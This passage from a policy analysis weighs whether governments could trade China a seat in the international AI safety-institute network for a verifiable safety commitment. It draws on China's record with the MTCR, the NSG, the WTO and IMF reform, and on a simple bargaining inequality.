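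China may also have made the pledge for reasons that had little to do with satellites or seats. An American official suspected that Beijing was partly thanking the administration for getting Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations that autumn. Senate Republicans were also trying to pass a law that would have required sanctions on Chinese missile exporters, and a public promise made such a law harder to justify.

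Neither side got what it expected. In the first months of 2001, a Chinese company reportedly delivered 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan, and on 1 September the United States imposed sanctions that blocked satellite exports. It had not approved any launches by then. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Make No Progress in Missile Talks* (2001) reports that in October US Secretary of State Colin Powell was still asking China to deal with contracts it had signed before the pledge. By October 2003, China had gone three years without a commercial satellite launch, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

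China nevertheless published the control list. The government issued the regulations on 22 August 2002 and the state news agency released them three days later, 21 months after the promise (Gordon (2002), in *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). The State Council of the People's Republic of China's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2002) list their purposes as strengthening export control and protecting state security and the public interest. A foreign ministry official, Liu Jieyi, told journalists that the regulations used legal means to carry out China's non-proliferation policy (Liu (2002), in *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*).

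The list is modelled on the MTCR's, but the dates make it doubtful that China issued it to gain membership. The list came out before September 2002, when the MTCR chairman who invited Beijing to take part began his term, and China did not write to say that it was ready to consider applying until a year after that. China more likely timed the list for a summit between Jiang and President George W. Bush, due in October 2002. Some Chinese officials may still have had membership in mind, since the MTCR was unlikely to consider an applicant without export controls.

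### The application of 2004

By early 2004 China clearly wanted to join the MTCR. In February Liu led a delegation to Paris for talks with 35 diplomats and experts from 15 member countries (MTCR 2004), who compared China's control list with their own. A second round in Beijing dealt with enforcement. China Daily (2004) reported that France wanted China in "at the earliest possible date", but the Arms Control Association wrote that other officials warned admission was not guaranteed.

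The date of China's application is uncertain. A Chinese government white paper, published by China Daily (2005), says that China formally applied in September 2004. An Arms Control Association text reposted by China Digital Times gives the date as July, while Zaborsky wrote in October 2004 that China had not yet applied. The white paper is the best evidence that China's government took a formal step. The July date may instead be when a vice foreign minister said publicly that China was willing to sign up.

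The members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October and did not agree to admit China or ten other applicants. An American official said that some members had concerns about China's export controls and behaviour, adding, "They're not there yet" (the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*). Two or three weeks earlier, Washington had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies and accused one, Xinshidai, of spreading missile technology. At their next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, the members decided not to take up China's bid, and China was still not a member in January 2015.

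The months of talks are the best evidence in any of these cases that the prospect of a seat could by itself influence Beijing. China let foreign officials review its export laws and sent senior people to explain them, though nobody had formally promised it satellites in return. But its exporters were slower than its laws to move towards the members' standard. Chinese organizations reportedly helped Pakistan towards serial production of missiles in the second half of 2003, and American intelligence officials alleged transfers to Iran in 2004, while the talks were going on.

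It is also hard to say how much the seat itself attracted China. Zaborsky, who supported admission, thought China hoped for access to new space technology, a return to launching American satellites, perhaps a part in the International Space Station, and trade concessions. He warned that China might be disappointed. Brazil had joined hoping for help with its space programme, but the United States then pressed it to curb the programme.

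Zaborsky also predicted that leaving China out would encourage it to go on selling missile technology. An American intelligence report covering 2011 found that Chinese suppliers, most of which it called private, were still sending missile-related goods to Pakistan. But they had been doing this before the refusal too, so the refusal may not have encouraged the sales. China kept its 2002 controls after Seoul, which suggests that it had other uses for them, and it did not set up a missile regime of its own.

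### Admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, did accept China in the same year, on 28 May 2004. The Bush administration supported China's admission despite objections from some members of Congress. Zaborsky reports that some officials in the administration, including John Bolton, privately opposed it.

The NSG's main condition is that members should supply reactors only to countries that accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspections at all their declared nuclear facilities. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, does not accept them. China had already built one reactor there, at Chashma, and signed a contract for another on 5 May 2004, three weeks before joining the NSG.

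The NSG's rules exempted contracts that a country had signed before joining, so the second reactor was allowed. Many members were angry about the timing. In October 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma, and in 2010 it promised to help finance them. The Obama administration said these would need an exemption from the group and that it would vote against one. China's foreign ministry answered that the new reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, so the old exemption covered them too. China reportedly signed the formal contract for the third reactor in 2013, and promised a $6.5 billion loan towards two more near Karachi.

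Membership did not stop China from doing what it most wanted to do in Pakistan. The NSG had no penalty to apply, and the United States did not press the matter very hard. American officials did not raise it in public at a high-level meeting in May 2011. Washington had also weakened the rule in 2008, when the NSG exempted India, which, like Pakistan, has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty.

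Membership may have affected China's behavior. China felt obliged to find a legal argument for the reactors, and it accepted international inspections at the sites. Without a seat, it might have sold Pakistan more, or on looser terms. This is impossible to check, but American officials could at least cite a rule against China, whereas on missiles they mostly had only sanctions to use.

Governments that admitted China to the NSG in the hope of binding it also gave it the power to block new members, because the group admits them by consensus. In 2016 China was the most prominent opponent of India's application, which failed. If the safety-institute network ever adopted a formal consensus rule, a Chinese seat would carry the same power.

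Zaborsky thought China had strong commercial reasons to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The country was planning to spend up to $35 billion on 30 reactors over a decade, and American officials had tied nuclear trade to its export record and membership in the group. So even in the clearest case of China taking a seat, membership came with access to nuclear trade.

### What China paid to enter the WTO

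China made by far its largest concessions to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO). It applied to rejoin the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in July 1986 and joined the WTO on 11 December 2001. In between, it negotiated separately with each member that asked for talks, agreed to open banking, telecoms and other services to foreign companies, and revised thousands of laws and regulations. Its average tariff fell from about 15% in 2001 to under 10% by 2010.

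China also accepted terms that other members did not have to meet. For 12 years, its accession protocol allowed other members to restrict surges in imports from China under an easier test than usual. For 15 years, they could use prices from third countries to decide whether Chinese companies were selling below cost, which made it easier to impose extra duties. The WTO would also review China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year.

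These terms weaken the objection that Beijing would refuse to make any special concession to join a club. It made several to join the WTO in 2001, although it resented some of them and later challenged the use of third-country prices through the WTO's dispute system.

China gained mainly market access by joining the WTO. Congress had been voting each year on whether to keep ordinary tariffs for Chinese goods, and one bad year in relations could have closed China's largest export market. Membership made those tariffs permanent. It also gave China a say in future trade rules and the right to bring complaints. China used that right within months, when it joined a case against American steel tariffs. No one can separate the value of these rights from the value of the exports, but Chinese exporters would have gained a great deal from the permanent tariffs even if China had never used the rights.

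China's reformers already wanted some of the concessions. Premier Zhu Rongji used the negotiations to push through changes that state companies and ministries had resisted, since he could say that foreigners required them. The offer of a seat in an AI body might similarly help Chinese officials who already favour stricter testing, but only if the rest of the government valued the seat enough for those officials to win the argument.

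China kept seeking WTO membership despite setbacks. It missed its goal of becoming a founding member in January 1995, and in April 1999 Clinton turned down generous terms that Zhu had brought to Washington. China suspended talks for some months after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade that May, but it reached a deal with the United States in November. China had no other WTO to join, and no group it could have founded would have opened the American market.

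### The IMF's delayed votes and China's bank

China was already a member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and was waiting for a larger share of the votes. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that would raise China's share from under 4% to about 6%, the third largest. The reform needed approval from countries holding 85% of the votes. The United States held about 17%, so the reform could not take effect without US approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015.

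The other members attached no particular condition to China's extra votes, so the votes were not an inducement in the strict sense. In June 2012, however, China pledged $43 billion to the IMF's emergency resources with the votes in mind. It stated with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa that their contributions were made in anticipation of full and timely reform. This is one of the few times Beijing has openly linked a contribution to a larger say. The pledge was a loan from very large reserves, though, so it cost China little.

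In October 2013, a year after the target date for the reform, Xi proposed a development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). It opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy. China holds about 26% of the votes. The most important decisions require three quarters of the votes, so China can block them.

Many people concluded that Congress had driven China to build its own institution. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said something close to this in 2015. The order of events is consistent with that conclusion, and the delay gave Beijing a good argument for recruiting other governments.

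But the AIIB does a different job from the IMF. The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, while the AIIB finances roads, railways and power lines. Its nearest equivalents are the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. The World Bank's members agreed in 2010 to raise China's vote from 2.8% to 4.4%, and did so without a years-long delay. At the Asian Development Bank, Japan and the United States each had more than twice China's votes, and members had not agreed on any reform that Congress could delay.

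China also had its own reasons to create the AIIB. It held nearly $4 trillion in foreign reserves that earned low returns, its construction companies needed work abroad, and Xi had just announced the overseas infrastructure programme now known as the Belt and Road Initiative. A Chinese think tank had reportedly suggested a bank of this kind as early as 2009, before the IMF reform existed. The reform finally took effect ten days after the AIIB opened, and Beijing showed no sign of losing interest in the bank.

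The delay probably made the AIIB easier to launch but did not cause it. China wanted both a larger say in one institution and the leadership of another, and the first was no substitute for the second. Similarly, Beijing might well have founded WAICO even if the safety-institute network had admitted China in 2024. The AIIB was much more successful than WAICO at attracting rich countries, perhaps because it offered their companies contracts and their governments a share in a bank.

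### How far the cases apply to AI

| Case | Asked of China | On offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR package, 1998 | Full export controls; no missile help to Iran | Support for entry; more satellite launches | China refused |
| Missile pledge, 2000 | No help with nuclear-capable missiles; a control list | Sanctions relief; launch licensing | China published the list in 2002; exports of components reportedly continued |
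| MTCR application, 2004 | Controls and conduct that satisfied every member | Membership | China opened its export laws to review; members did not admit it |
| NSG, 2004 | Reactor sales only under full-scope safeguards | Membership; better prospects for nuclear trade | China joined, then built more reactors in Pakistan |
| WTO, 2001 | Lower tariffs, new laws, special restrictions | Secure market access; a say in trade rules | China accepted and joined |
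| IMF reform, 2010–2016 | No specific condition | A larger vote, which came years late | China founded the AIIB during the delay |

China changed its conduct most in the WTO case, where membership offered the largest material benefit and a court-like system enforced the terms. The MTCR and the NSG resemble the safety-institute network much more closely in form. In those cases, China published rules and made legal arguments, but only partly changed what its companies sold. Judging by these cases, a seat in the network might persuade China to publish a testing policy like those abroad. It would be much less likely to make a Chinese developer hold back a model that the government wanted released.

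In most of these cases China was also weaker than it is now. Its economy in 2001 was about an eighth the size of America's. Its rockets failed repeatedly in the 1990s, and it needed American permission to launch most foreign satellites because American companies built them or supplied the parts. In AI, China is close to the frontier and has WAICO, so it needs admission to AI bodies less than it needed admission to the WTO. Chips are the exception, since Washington controls them much as it controlled satellites in 1998.

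China rejected the MTCR as a cartel when it was weak and applied to join six years later, when it was richer and had just put its first astronaut into orbit. Its interest in such clubs grew with its power, probably because it began to see itself as one of the countries that ought to run them. A stronger China therefore wouldn't necessarily care less about seats.

Missile exports were also easier to monitor than AI models. American intelligence could follow shipments to Pakistan and overhear a phone call about a chemical, but the members still argued for years about whether China was keeping its word. A government checking whether a Chinese company had tested a model properly before release would usually have much less evidence, unless the company or Beijing gave it access.

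Americans would also remember that components went to Pakistan after the 2000 pledge, while Chinese officials would remember that the satellites never came. If Washington now offered a seat together with chips, Beijing would have good reason to ask for the chips first.

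## Whether a seat can be exchanged for a safety commitment

A government that wants to trade a seat for a safety commitment has to supply the seat, say exactly what it wants in return, check whether China has complied, and withdraw the seat if it has not. A seat is harder to promise and to withdraw than a chip licence, which Washington can grant or refuse one at a time.

### Who can supply the seat

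The United States cannot trade places in ISO or ITU for a safety commitment, because China is already a member of both and other members help decide who gets the posts it lacks. An American official could promise to lobby for a Chinese candidate, but that promise is worth much less than the post.

The safety-institute network is a more realistic place for an exchange, because China is outside it and only ten members would have to agree. But the network has published no admission procedure, so Beijing cannot tell whether a majority would be enough or whether one member could block it. Suppose Britain makes the offer, all nine other members must agree, and each is 97% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all nine agree is about 76%. In reality they would consult each other, and American opposition alone would probably block the offer. The members would therefore do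 better to agree on the offer before anyone approaches Beijing.

### What to ask for, and who would check

Drezner (1999) argues in *The trouble with carrots* that governments rarely offer inducements when they cannot observe or enforce what the other side promises. His example is a ban on nuclear tests, which governments monitor by looking for tremors. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a test after detecting unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea. It dropped the claim months later, after outside experts concluded that a nuclear explosion could not have produced the readings.

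AI safety testing would cause more disputes of this kind. If a Chinese model proved dangerous after release, the developer might have skipped the tests, or run them honestly and missed the problem. Foreign institutes would not learn which, even if they tested the model themselves.

The members should therefore ask for steps that outsiders can see. They could ask China to name an office with legal power to demand access to unreleased models, and to require developers to send that office their test results. A more demanding request would be for China to let a foreign institute repeat the tests on a few models each year before their release.

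China does not yet have such an office. Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, describes oversight divided among several ministries and agencies. Many of the most technically experienced people work in research institutes that cannot make a company give access to its most advanced models or internal records. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so Beijing is at least considering the subject.

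Beijing could reasonably ask for the same checks in return, and Washington would struggle to provide them. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute.

Rewards make compliance somewhat easier to check than threats do, because a government that hopes for a reward wants to show that it has complied, while one that fears punishment only needs to avoid being caught. But the political scientist Baldwin warns in the 1971 article *The Power of Positive Sanctions* that the recipient may falsify the evidence, so whoever offers the reward still needs its own way of checking.

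### Taking the seat back

The members could stop inviting Chinese experts to meetings, but those experts would still know the methods they had learned. The members would also have to decide in advance whether China would have a say in its own suspension, since the Network usually works by consensus.

Baldwin's main point about rewards is that whether something counts as one depends on what the recipient expected. A $100 bonus disappoints an employee who expected $200. After several years as a member, China would expect to remain one and would regard suspension as a punishment.

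A fixed-term seat would be easier to withdraw if China broke its commitment. The members could admit China for two years and renew the seat only if it had kept the commitment. Beijing would know from the start that the seat could lapse, and nobody would have to propose expelling China. The members would still have to be willing to let the seat lapse, perhaps in the middle of a useful project.

### When Beijing would accept

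A simple inequality shows what Beijing would have to weigh. It should accept the offer if

p(V − S) + g > c

where:

- **V** is the value of the seat to Beijing
- **S** is the value of the best substitute, such as WAICO or the dialogue with Washington
- **p** is the chance that the other side keeps its promise
- **g** is the value of any goods added to the offer
- **c** is the cost to Beijing of the safety commitment.

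If Beijing refuses, it keeps the substitute, worth S, and gives up nothing. If it accepts, it gives up c, receives the goods, worth g, and has a chance p of getting the seat, worth V. If the promise fails, it falls back on the substitute. Accepting is therefore worth pV + (1 − p)S + g − c, which is more than S exactly when p(V − S) + g > c.

The following numbers are invented. Let V = 10, p = 0.8 and c = 5.

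| Offer | S | g | p(V − S) + g | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat alone, weak substitute | 2 | 0 | 6.4 | Accept |
| Seat alone, strong substitute | 6 | 0 | 3.2 | Refuse |
| Seat and goods, strong substitute | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | Accept |

With these values of V, p and c, the seat alone is enough only if the substitute is worth less than 3.75. If the substitute is worth 6, a more reliable promise would still not be enough, because even a certain seat would add only 4 to what Beijing already has, less than the 5 it would give up by making the commitment.

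The inequality assumes that the goods are certain to arrive. If Beijing thought they were only as reliable as the seat, goods worth 2 would count for 1.6, the total would be 4.8, and it would refuse. Beijing might well discount the goods this way after its experience with satellite licences in 2000. Delivering them at the start would avoid the problem.

Beijing would also refuse if it expected to get the seat without making a safety commitment. Suppose the substitute is worth only 2, but Beijing sees an even chance that the members will eventually admit it without conditions. Refusing is then worth 6, halfway between the value of the substitute and that of the seat. This expectation would damage the exchange as much as a much stronger WAICO would, and the members could create it themselves by publicly stressing how much they need China.

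Nobody can measure how much Beijing values a seat or how much a safety commitment would burden it, and the officials who would enjoy the recognition would not have to answer for delays at Chinese companies. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee compliance. If Beijing expected no checks, it might accept even a poor offer, because the commitment would require little more than an announcement.

### Research on rewards and on China's choices

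Baldwin wanted political scientists to study rewards as seriously as threats. He argued that the greatest burden on a government comes from threats that fail and promises that succeed, because those are the ones it has to carry out. A government that offered China a seat would give up little if the offer succeeded, unless China used the seat to win arguments that the other members cared about.

Baldwin also suggests that rewards make the recipient more willing to cooperate on other subjects, while punishments leave resentment. But a government known for rewarding cooperation gives others a reason to cause trouble and wait for a reward. Baldwin reached these conclusions by deduction, intuition and borrowing from other disciplines such as psychology. He calls them tentative hypotheses and did not test them on political cases.

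Drezner used data on 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering or cutting economic and military aid. The United States offered a reward in 68 of them. The offer succeeded in 26 of 30 cases when the recipient was a democracy, and in 25 of 38 when it was not. He attributes the difference to democracies' greater ability to make credible promises.

A success rate of about two thirds with non-democracies is weak evidence that an offer to China would work. Washington chose when to make these offers and probably avoided many hopeless ones. They also involved aid, not seats, and few of the recipients can have been as powerful as China is today.

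Drezner also argues that international organizations make inducements easier to use because they provide a regular place to bargain, spread information about who has complied, and give members a reason to protect their reputations. He supports this with examples, such as governments paying for votes in the UN, but did not test it on the 191 cases. The Network could do some of these things if China joined, though it has no formal way to monitor promises.

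Kastner, Pearson and Rector's *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (2016), a study of China's strategy in international organizations, argues that a rising power invests in an international arrangement when it has poor alternatives. When it has good alternatives, its behaviour depends on whether the other countries need its support. If they do, it threatens to withhold that support until it wins concessions; otherwise it accepts the arrangement and benefits from their work.

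For AI, this theory's predictions depend on the task. The Network's members can write guidance on testing without China, and Chinese laboratories can use it for free, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory already does with British software. A worldwide limit on dangerous models, however, would not work without China. If Beijing is satisfied with its alternatives, the theory predicts that it will use the guidance without making a safety commitment to get a seat, and demand large concessions in return for accepting the limit.

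The article's evidence comes from two cases, North Korea's nuclear programme and the regulation of international finance. Kastner and his co-authors later wrote a book that covers more cases, including security in Central Asia. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the title of that chapter describes China as moving "from accept to invest". Case studies like these can show that the theory explains changes in China's behaviour, but not how often its predictions would be correct. None of the cases involved a seat offered in return for a safety limit.

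The book also considers the alternatives open to the established powers, according to the Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week*. The Network's members have a fairly good alternative as long as Chinese developers publish their weights, so they might not offer much in return for a commitment that Beijing considers burdensome.

A good alternative may not stop China from wanting a seat. Wang and Sampson (2021) find that in economic governance China has consistently combined cooperation with confrontation, particularly where it has outside options such as regional trade agreements. WAICO might therefore make Beijing less willing to make a safety commitment in exchange for a place in the Network, but still happy to accept a place offered without conditions.

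### Tiers of membership

The most detailed plan for a partial seat is Adan and colleagues' November 2024 proposal for the Network. Core members would be countries with established institutes. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the members share, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but would watch decisions without voting. Observers could be universities, companies, international organizations or individuals, and would work on particular projects.

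Adan and colleagues suggest either making China an associate or admitting selected Chinese institutions as observers. Associate status would give Beijing official recognition and an early view of the Network's guidance. In return, the members could ask Beijing to set up the office with access to unreleased models, which would be a much smaller concession than agreeing to hold models back.

China might reject the offer because of the rank itself. Under this plan, associates are mainly countries just starting work on AI safety, though they can also be countries that core members distrust. Beijing might take either description as an insult, especially if countries with no advanced AI developers of their own had a vote. The members could promise to promote China after two years of compliance, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would still agree to the promotion then.

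The plan also includes a real exchange of a seat for a safety commitment, but for companies rather than China. Adan and colleagues suggest requiring AI companies to meet existing voluntary safety commitments before they can become observers, and expect this to encourage companies to make and keep such commitments.

The members could extend this offer to Chinese developers. Lee and Hedlin describe a draft system from the developer Z.ai and Concordia that sorts models into green, yellow and red. The developer can release a green model in full. It releases a yellow model in stages or keeps its weights private during testing, and it holds back a red model until a review. A company that adopted this system and let outsiders check its decisions could earn an observer seat. The company that accepted the restrictions would also receive the benefit, which is rarely true of a deal between governments.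 But the arrangement would not bind Beijing, and a competitor could decline to take part.

### Single projects with Chinese institutions

The members could also work with China without giving it any kind of membership. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has worked with BAAI, the state-backed laboratory in Beijing, on red-teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses). Adan and colleagues recommend fixed-term projects for such partnerships, so that any difficulties end with the project.

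IAPS recommends different Chinese partners for different kinds of work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has a set of tests called SALAD-Bench, which includes checks on whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A joint project could run SALAD-Bench and a foreign test on the same open-weight model and compare the results. The Chinese researchers would gain experience and shared credit. In return, their partners could ask them to publish the results and to repeat the test on their own laboratory's next model before its release.

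A project like this would give the Chinese government little recognition, so it could not secure a national commitment in return. BAAI is on the US Entity List, which may discourage American researchers from joining a project that Singapore could run without difficulty. The partners would also have to agree on a subject. CAICT, another institution that IAPS recommends, runs a testing platform that checks models for violent content and gender bias, but also for "public order and morality", a standard that foreign institutes might not want to endorse.

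### Mutual recognition of tests

Mutual recognition of safety tests, which China encouraged in its 2025 action plan, would be worth more to Chinese exporters than a seat at meetings. It would also give the members a good reason to ask for access to Chinese laboratories, since no regulator should accept results from a laboratory it cannot inspect. The members could require these laboratories to use an agreed method, admit foreign inspectors, and let another institute repeat a sample of the tests.

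However, recognition has little value where the law requires no test, so a Chinese developer would gain little from American recognition as long as Washington leaves most testing to the companies. EU recognition could be more useful, but the Network cannot grant it on behalf of European regulators.

The other risk is that one country's laboratory might pass models too easily. Developers might then send their models there, and every government in the arrangement would have to accept the results or break the agreement. A government might also suspect cheating when results differ only because of small differences in method, like those in the institutes' first joint test. Negotiators could limit the first agreement to one narrow risk and one testing method, and add others once laboratories in both countries had produced matching results.

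### Support for a Chinese convenor

Other governments could encourage their national bodies to support a Chinese convenor for SC 42's working group on robustness and functional safety. This would give China a visible post and some influence over the agenda. In return, those governments could ask China to adopt the group's standards at home, which it has not always done with standards whose development it led.

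The post of convenor would be a weak reward by Baldwin's test, because China has already gained a similar one through the ordinary procedure and may expect to gain more. A convenor is also supposed to be neutral. If the other experts learned that the post was part of a political bargain, they might trust even an able Chinese engineer less in the job. Governments would do better to support a candidate on merit and ask for nothing in return.

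### The dispute over conditions

People who want China in the Network disagree about whether it should have to make a commitment first. An unconditional seat would let Chinese and foreign experts get to know each other before a crisis. Chatham House's *Engage China to Uphold Multilateralism – But Not at Any Cost* (2019) argues more generally that supporters of the international order should look for interests they share with China and use them to draw it further into that order.

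The habits that supporters hope for may not develop. China can also use membership to change or obstruct rules it dislikes, according to Brookings' *What China’s institutional statecraft could mean for the international order*. Brookings' example is the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that governments should act to prevent mass atrocities, which China accepted and then worked to limit in definition and use. Kastner and colleagues also give reason for doubt. They explain changes in China's behaviour by its alternatives and bargaining position, though they present this as an addition to theories about learned habits.

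Supporters of an unconditional seat could answer that it creates leverage later, because China would then have something to lose. Drezner describes this kind of leverage working on South Korea, which was trying to buy a plant that could have helped it make nuclear weapons. The United States reportedly threatened to stop about $500 million in loans and loan guarantees, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in January 1976. But South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and for nuclear technology, and China would depend far less on a seat in the Network.

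The case for conditions is that the members would otherwise give away the one thing they have that China lacks. A government that already has the seat has no further reason to make a safety commitment in return for it. The objection is that conditions look like tutelage, with the existing members deciding when China is ready to join. Beijing regards participation as a right, so this is a practical problem as well as a matter of pride. If the condition reduced the seat's value from 10 to 8 in the table's first example, the total would fall from 6.4 to 4.8, and Beijing would refuse an offer it would otherwise have accepted.

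Applying the same condition to every member would remove much of the insult to China. But if the condition were mandatory testing before release, the United States would need a new law to meet it. The members could choose an easier condition, such as publishing a testing policy, but China might have done that anyway.

Attaching conditions to seats could also slow China's own safety work. Beijing is already preparing rules on AI agents and tests for large models. If foreign governments began to reward such steps, Beijing would have a reason to delay the next one until someone made an offer. This is Baldwin's warning about rewarding cooperation, and it is a strong argument for offering seats only in exchange for things Beijing has no domestic reason to do, such as letting foreigners test unreleased models.

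Singer and colleagues suggest working less on formal structures and more on helping to bring shared technical concerns into China's own policy. They point to the Chinese companies that adopted a domestic version of the Seoul safety commitments. This approach avoids the quarrel over status but would give foreign governments no promise they could hold Beijing to.

One compromise is to offer workshops and contacts freely but make membership conditional on the commitment. Free contact could, however, replace part of what the seat would bring. If free contact were worth 2 to Beijing, the substitute in the first example would rise from 2 to 4, the total would be 4.8, and the exchange would fail. But the meetings might convince Chinese officials that the members keep their promises. If p rose from 0.8 to 0.9 as a result, the total would be 5.4 and Beijing would accept. Free contact therefore helps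 the exchange only if it builds enough trust to make up for the value it gives away. The members could improve the odds by sharing technical material freely but withholding official recognition and a part in drafting until China made the commitment.
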